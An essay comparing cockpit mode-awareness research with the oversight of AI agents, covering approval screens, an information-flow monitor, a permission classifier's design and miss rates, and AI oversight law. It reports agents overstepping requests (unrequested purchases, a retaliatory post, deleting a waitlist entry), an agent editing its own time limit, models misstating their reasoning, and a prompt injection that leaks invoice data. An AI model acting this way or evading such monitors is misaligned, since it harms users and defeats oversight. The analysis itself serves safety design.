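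An agent's account of *why* it did something is harder to check, because no log records the reason. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judged explanations by whether they predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. They found, for example, that Google's Gemma 3 misread a short function for producing random numbers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said it returned 2 to 9. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

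The function does not treat its inputs as a maximum and a minimum, so the names had misled the model. Someone reading the original answer might have guessed this, but could confirm it only by changing the names and asking again. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI system predict the results of such changes.

Other researchers have used the same approach by slipping a hint, in the form of a suggested answer, into a question. They see whether the model's answer changes, then check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models denied seeing any hint although it had influenced their answers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on model reasoning, concludes that written reasoning often doesn't reflect how a model reached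 its answer. The size of the problem varies. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions a test in which the written reasoning of models trained to reason at length was much more faithful than that of ordinary models, though the test used only one type of hint.

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently attacked people in simulated versions of a security incident, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

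An agent's ability to talk therefore weakens the cockpit lesson about silence only slightly, and in one respect it makes the problem worse. A pilot who gets no information from the automation may stay uneasy and check the altitude, but a user who reads that the work is complete has a reason to stop checking.

Having the agent ask questions seems more promising than having it explain itself. If an agent asks whether to delete duplicate orders or only list them, the owner can answer from what they know about the shop, without having to trust the agent's account of itself. But this helps only if the agent recognises that it should ask, and none of these studies measured how often agents recognise this.

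### When the agent fills in the request

An autopilot accepts a few kinds of target, such as altitude, heading or speed. Because the target is exact, a pilot can compare it with the instruments. But the autopilot does not infer what the pilot meant. In the 737 simulator, several pilots entered a new target without switching on the mode that would follow it, then expected the aircraft to respond. Another crewmember would have understood that a pilot who dials in a lower altitude probably wants to descend.

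Agents usually make this kind of inference. If the shop owner writes only that the checkout page rejects some postcodes, an agent will normally treat this as a request to fix the page. This is much of what makes agents useful, and it makes the cockpit findings about incomplete commands less applicable to them. Those findings still apply sometimes, as they did to the people who gave Operator and Manus instructions one step at a time.

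An agent can also make the opposite error and infer too much. A journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, the maintainer of a software project rejected an agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

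Wang and colleagues classify both cases as boundary violations, the most common of their twelve kinds of failure. Some of the 261 incidents had a different cause. Snapchat's chatbot, for example, told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. The problem was a false statement about what the system could access, rather than a wrong guess about what the user wanted.

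The supervisor of an autopilot has to give it a complete instruction, but the supervisor of an agent also has to tell it where to stop. This is harder because nobody can list everything they don't want. For example, few people who ask an agent about cheap eggs would think to add that it should not buy any. The agent's interpretation of a request is also harder to check than an autopilot's target, which stays on the panel where either pilot can read it. Unless the agent presents a plan first, its interpretation may not be visible until it acts.

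The consequences differ too. If a pilot forgets to engage a mode, the aircraft continues as it was. This can be dangerous near the ground, but at cruising altitude the pilot often has time to notice and engage it. By the time anyone notices that an agent has exceeded a request, the agent has already acted, possibly affecting a stranger. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list as a test. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place.

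## Which cockpit remedies work for AI agents?

Sarter and Woods suggested several remedies for lost mode awareness: fewer and simpler modes, training for rare situations, displays of past and predicted behaviour, signals through senses other than sight, and forcing functions, which block an action until somebody has dealt with a problem. They reported no cockpit tests of these ideas and wrote that researchers had "barely begun" the work needed to advise designers. Each remedy now has some counterpart for AI agents. The evidence is strongest for software that blocks dangerous actions from outside the model, weaker for better approval screens, and thin for the rest.

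### Fewer and simpler modes

Removing a mode prevents supervisors from confusing it with another. But Sarter and Woods expected designers to find this hard, because customers want different things from the same system and the most efficient way to fly varies with the circumstances.

Designers can also keep a mode and remove some of the ways into it, as Airbus did with the A320's altitude knob after Bangalore. A computer search can show that such a change removes a mismatch from the logic, but not that pilots make fewer mistakes afterwards.

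The nearest counterpart for agents is an organisation that chooses one permission mode for everybody. According to Anthropic, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer relies on manually maintained lists of permitted commands. Another company, Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. A shared default should make it easier to take over a colleague's session, but Anthropic presents these companies as satisfied customers and gives no figures on mode errors.

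Leaving a simpler mode can also have effects the user doesn't expect. When the shop owner leaves auto mode, for example, the old rule for Python scripts takes effect again. The harness could instead ask the owner to confirm each broad rule at that point. That would be closer to what Airbus did, because the mode change would no longer have a second effect that nobody requested.

### Practising for the rare case

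Some pilots in the 737 simulator knew how the autothrottle behaved but did not use that knowledge when they had to stop. Sarter and Woods therefore wanted pilots to practice making decisions in context during training, instead of just learning more facts. They also pointed out that well-engineered automation works in most routine situations, so its problems appear in ones that any one pilot rarely meets. This means airlines have to keep paying for training to maintain knowledge that their pilots hardly ever use.

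In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz describe airline simulator training in which instructors routinely introduce faults, so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. They do not say how much this training helps.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes something similar for people who supervise agents. An organisation would plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them. Someone who misses one might get a break, a different task or more training. Supervisors would also regularly do the work without AI, to keep the expertise they need to judge the agent's output.

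Anthropic's study of paid testers in effect used a canary, and the same method would work in a real project. The study measured how often people miss such a command, but it did not test whether learning they had missed one makes them more careful.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that canaries are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff. People might also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones. Still, practice on faults seems more promising than longer explanations, because the people who learned more about how a writing assistant worked then accepted more of its mistakes.

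### A record of what the agent did

Sarter and Woods suggested a "history" display that would show what instructions the automation had received, what it had done, and what it would do next in its current modes. At Bangalore, a display of the last few selections might have shown the pilots at a glance why the aircraft was in open descent.

Agents already keep a detailed record, but it is often too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents. The researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which a supervisor reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read.

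A shorter record is not necessarily safer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) cites another 2026 study in which a redesigned record helped people find an agent's errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

Some mistakes are visible only in the record of an agent's steps. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its ordinary work. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's check, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

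For another task, the lead researcher used a simple graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so when one line goes up, the other should go down. If the lines don't follow this pattern, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Pilots do much the same when they watch altitude and speed rather than the mode label, because they are checking the result, not the automation's description of itself. The shop owner, who can't read code, could watch the number of completed orders per hour.

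Passi and Singh argue for this kind of selective display, which they call "actionable" transparency, over one that shows everything. But the graph can fail to show errors. One programming language used in the laboratory counted video frames from zero and another from one. If an agent overlooked this, it would attach every label to the wrong frame, and the graph could still look right.

### Showing the consequence of a whole workflow

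An approval prompt may look harmless even when the record contains evidence that the action is wrong. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw rows that the agent copied several steps earlier.

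They tested four approval screens:

- The conventional screen gave a short description of the next action.
- The second screen added the exact details of that action.
- The third screen added the user's original restrictions and a full log in time order.
- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

In the invoice example, the consequence screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's rule.

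Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, took part. Twenty used each screen, and each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The researchers also tested whether people understood what they were approving.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 |
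| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The evidence that stating the consequence helped further is weaker. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the consequence screen and 39 of 120 with the full log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

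The consequence screen did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files.

The cockpit evidence gives some reason to expect that stating consequences would help. In the eye-tracking study, nine pilots looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing. A message saying that the aircraft would not start descending at the planned point would have spared them having to remember what the label implied. But nobody in the study saw such a message, so the evidence only makes the idea more plausible.

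The better screen also takes longer to use. At the median times in the table, answering 100 prompts a day would take 27 minutes with the conventional screen and 55 minutes with the consequence screen. The consequence screen therefore seems better suited to a few important requests than to every command.

These results probably overstate how careful people are in ordinary work. Even with the conventional screen, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two studies used different requests, but the volunteers also knew their job was to approve or refuse, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

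This is another argument for canaries. If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who answers 100 a day will meet a dangerous one about every ten days. Planting ten canaries in every 1,000 prompts would raise this to about one a day, which might stop people from expecting every request to be harmless.

### Why an agent's next steps are hard to display

Sarter and Woods noted that a display of predicted behaviour would have to be "intelligent", because what automation will do depends on future events. In an aircraft, engineers at least know how the automation will respond to each event. If the pilot changes nothing and the aircraft reaches its target altitude, it will level off. A computer can draw that path in advance and redraw it when the wind or the target changes.

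An agent's supervisor can't be sure what the agent will encounter or how it will respond. The shop owner's agent, for example, may open a file and find an old discount rule that nobody mentioned. It might leave the rule alone, ask about it or delete it, and no specification determines which.

The plan that an agent presents for approval is the closest thing to a prediction, and people seem to examine it more carefully than they examine permission prompts.

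But the model generates the plan as text, while the aircraft's display would calculate a path from the rules that control the flight. Passi and Singh report that agents' plans often change during a task. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nevertheless treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

A small chance of departing from the plan at each step adds up over many steps. If a plan has 20 steps and the agent has an independent 95% chance of keeping to each one, it will follow the whole plan only 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Many departures will be sensible, since an agent that couldn't respond to what it found would be much less useful. But the owner needs to hear about the departures that aren't sensible before they take effect, and one approval at the start can't provide that.

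A developer could instead run many copies of the agent from the same point and show the user how often each outcome occurred. This would be expensive, and the copies could not safely send real emails or charge real cards. Showing what the agent *cannot* do is easier. If the operating system prevents the agent from writing outside one folder, the harness can display that limit without predicting the model's behaviour.

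Approval should also apply only to the action the user saw. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if any detail of the action changes after the user reviews it.

### Reaching a supervisor who is looking elsewhere

Pilots' eyes are often busy, so Sarter and Woods suggested announcing mode changes through sound or touch. US rules already require more urgent messages, such as cockpit warnings and cautions, to reach the crew through at least two senses, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013). But if a tone sounded for every mode change, including those that don't warrant a warning, crews might learn to ignore the tones. The Indian government gave a similar reason for rejecting a new thrust alert after the Bangalore crash.

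An agent's supervisor has a different problem, because they may not be at the screen. A sound or a message to their phone could help, especially when a change does not interrupt the work. For example, the agent may continue for hours after the harness compacts the conversation or another model takes over.

The notice also has to explain what the change means. "GPT-5.2 answered this request" is useful only to someone who knows how that model differs from the one they chose. Users could act on a notice that a less capable model had answered and that security work should be checked again. There is little evidence on how well people respond to either kind of notice. The exception is the notices about Claude Code's effort setting, after which most users kept the lower default.

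Nobody reads a notice while an agent runs unattended overnight. It is better then to send the notice to the surrounding software, as OpenAI does for developers, so that the software can stop the work.

### Blocking an action

A forcing function does not depend on anyone noticing a signal. It can make an impossible request inexpressible, ignore a forbidden action, or ask what the user meant and help them do it properly. Sarter and Woods saw a serious difficulty with these designs. Unless each intention has only one correct action, the system has to infer what the user wants and have enough information about the situation to determine whether the action suits it. Otherwise it will question almost everything and interrupt people at the wrong moments.

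Some blocks on agents avoid this difficulty because they apply regardless of what the user wants. In auto mode, for example, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must either switch to another mode or run the command themselves. Running the command themselves seems safer, because switching modes would restore the broad permission rules that auto mode suspends.

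An agent must not be able to remove the block. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Auto mode's default rules prohibit an agent from changing its own permission settings.

Hossain and colleagues tested a block that tracks information through a task. Their monitor records which files the agent used to make each new file, so it can detect raw invoice rows in a report whose name doesn't suggest them. They ran two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on tasks that contained malicious instructions. Without the block, the models carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. With it, they did so in 6 and 7. The models completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks with the block, falling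 from 104 to 100 of 120 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other.

This effect is much larger and clearer than any difference between the approval screens, but it depends on a complete record. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor's detection rate for violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%. The monitor also blocked whatever it could not assess, which reduced completion of legitimate tasks to 77%. The tests used 24 scripted attack scenarios, and a real company's tools would probably leave more gaps in the record.

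### How auto mode's classifier decides

Anthropic's classifier tries to infer the user's intention, which Sarter and Woods thought a forcing function would often need to do. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic introduced the classifier as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users in July.

Anthropic describes how the original version handled an action that the harness did not already allow:

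1. The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools.
2. The classifier answers yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is yes, the classifier looks again and reasons in writing before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block.

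If the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. Removing tool results keeps out hostile instructions in web pages and files, but it also removes useful evidence. For example, if the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

A separate detector scans tool results for hostile instructions and warns the agent if it finds any. The classifier also checks work when an agent delegates it to a subagent and when the subagent returns it. The first check matters because the delegating agent's instruction looks like a user request to the subagent.

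Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its staff, on dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

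The second look makes the system usable, because without it the system would block 85 of every 1,000 ordinary actions and interrupt people constantly, though it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those examples were all actions that somebody had refused or flagged afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

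In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it may treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the code's history, which the request does not clearly give. Even so, a language model can infer intentions well enough to make this forcing function practical.

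Anthropic has since improved the classifier in response to test attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, and the share of those attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, hidden instructions failed to hijack any of three Claude models in auto mode, in 720 attempts on each. This is only weak evidence that the classifier works, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

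### What aviation and AI law require

Since 2013, US law has had a rule on how cockpit equipment should work for the crew who operate it. Existing rules already covered training, qualifications and equipment, but a working group had found that design could contribute to crew error and wanted more explicit requirements (Federal Register, 2013).

The result was section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers large airliners. The text in the eCFR, the code's online edition, requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way where its behaviour matters to the crew's work. The design must also let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The controls and displays must let the crew know what effect their actions have had, if safety depends on it. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, uses nearly the same wording in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

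The rule allows for mistakes that good design does not prevent, and the guidance in FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) aims to help crews detect and manage them.

The effect of the A320's original altitude knob depended on whether the aircraft had begun to level off, so it would be hard to call the knob unambiguous. Much of an agent's harness could probably meet the aviation standard. The model could not meet it for every output, but the standard covers only behaviour that matters to the crew's work. Similarly, the shop owner needs to know whether an agent can delete customer records, but doesn't need to predict how it will word its report.

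The European Union's AI Act puts more of its emphasis on the supervisor. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the duty, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
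- interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 requires the supervisor to be ready for unpredictable behaviour, but does not require the system to be predictable. This may be the only realistic approach for a learned model, but it gives the supervisor more to do. A stop button would have been little use to PocketOS, because its database was deleted in seconds.

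*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a similar criticism of the duty to make supervisors aware of over-reliance, arguing that the law does not deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of the problem. The cockpit evidence supports this. A pilot can know that people trust automation too much and still not know how the autothrottle behaves during take-off.

Article 14's rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is closer to cockpit practice. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

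The rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Even then, an agent that repairs a shop's checkout page would probably not count as high-risk.

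### Should a person check each action?

Sarter and Woods considered "management by consent", an arrangement much like today's approval prompts. Every member of the team, human or machine, would have to agree to an instruction before it took effect. Everyone would then know what the automation had been told to do, and could better predict what it would do next. But the arrangement seemed counterproductive to Sarter and Woods, because automation and teamwork are supposed to reduce each person's work.

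Sellen and Horvitz want people to stay actively involved. They compare AI to a co-pilot, who can do parts of the work while the pilot directs it and makes the critical decisions. People are bad at watching for rare events. In a classic study that Sellen and Horvitz cite, even highly motivated volunteers struggled to concentrate on such a task for more than about half an hour. They would therefore limit how much the system does before a person takes part, and would sometimes have the AI check the person's work, as a spelling checker does.

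This does not support adding more approval prompts, because someone who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day is much closer to the bored monitor that Sellen and Horvitz worry about than to a pilot directing a flight. Sellen and Horvitz also accept automation without detailed oversight when the stakes are low and people understand the system's behaviour well. The cockpit evidence supports their concern about passive monitoring, since pilots often failed to look at mode labels or to act on them. It is less clear that involvement solves the problem, because the Bangalore crew were flying by hand and still lost track of their speed.

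Anthropic has the classifier check routine actions and leaves the most serious ones to people. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. It concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, but argues that few people do.

The tester study supports this more strongly than its headline figures do. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had blocked only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so the human check would have added almost nothing.

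But those commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted, which made them easier for the classifier to catch. It does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant, which the user can judge best. Some of the 52 real dangerous actions were in Anthropic's test only because an employee had refused them. Among the flagged sessions from May and June, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This also favours auto mode, although people may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

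Passi and Singh think effective oversight takes more than putting a person in the loop, however often that person is asked for approval. They divide it into four parts: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time to prevent harm. Builders tend to provide for intervention, with pause buttons and approval prompts, and to neglect knowledge and observation. The user may then become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility, for instance by giving supervisors enough time and the authority to halt the work.

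Cockpit evidence supports this position more than the other three. The Bangalore pilots had the displays and controls they needed to intervene but lacked a working knowledge of the mode, and the inquiry still put most of the blame on them. Passi and Singh's evidence about agents is narrower, since their detailed cases come from one laboratory whose scientists were deliberately testing the agents.

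Mitchell and colleagues, including Passi, make a stronger claim in their August 2026 paper, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that long sessions tire people, and that over months or years people lose the skills they need to judge the work. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies treat approvals as evidence of success when they train new models, tired supervisors will reward confident plans that are easy to skim, and later models may produce more of them.

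Mitchell and colleagues would deliberately add some effort back to supervision. A supervisor might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent could also finish a sensible unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the supervisor judges related actions at once. Mitchell and colleagues admit that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. They also consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the user has to keep track of.

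The decline among Anthropic's testers over a session fits the claim about fatigue, but it could have other causes. The 737 simulator study and the survey of 202 pilots give weaker support to the claim about lasting damage. They show that experience often fails to correct a false belief, not that it makes people worse. Sellen and Horvitz write that the aviation industry has known for decades that pilots' skills fade when automation does the flying, but they mean skills the pilots once had. The shop owner never learned to read code, so the knowledge the owner is most likely to lose is about the shop itself, such as which customers get a discount and why.
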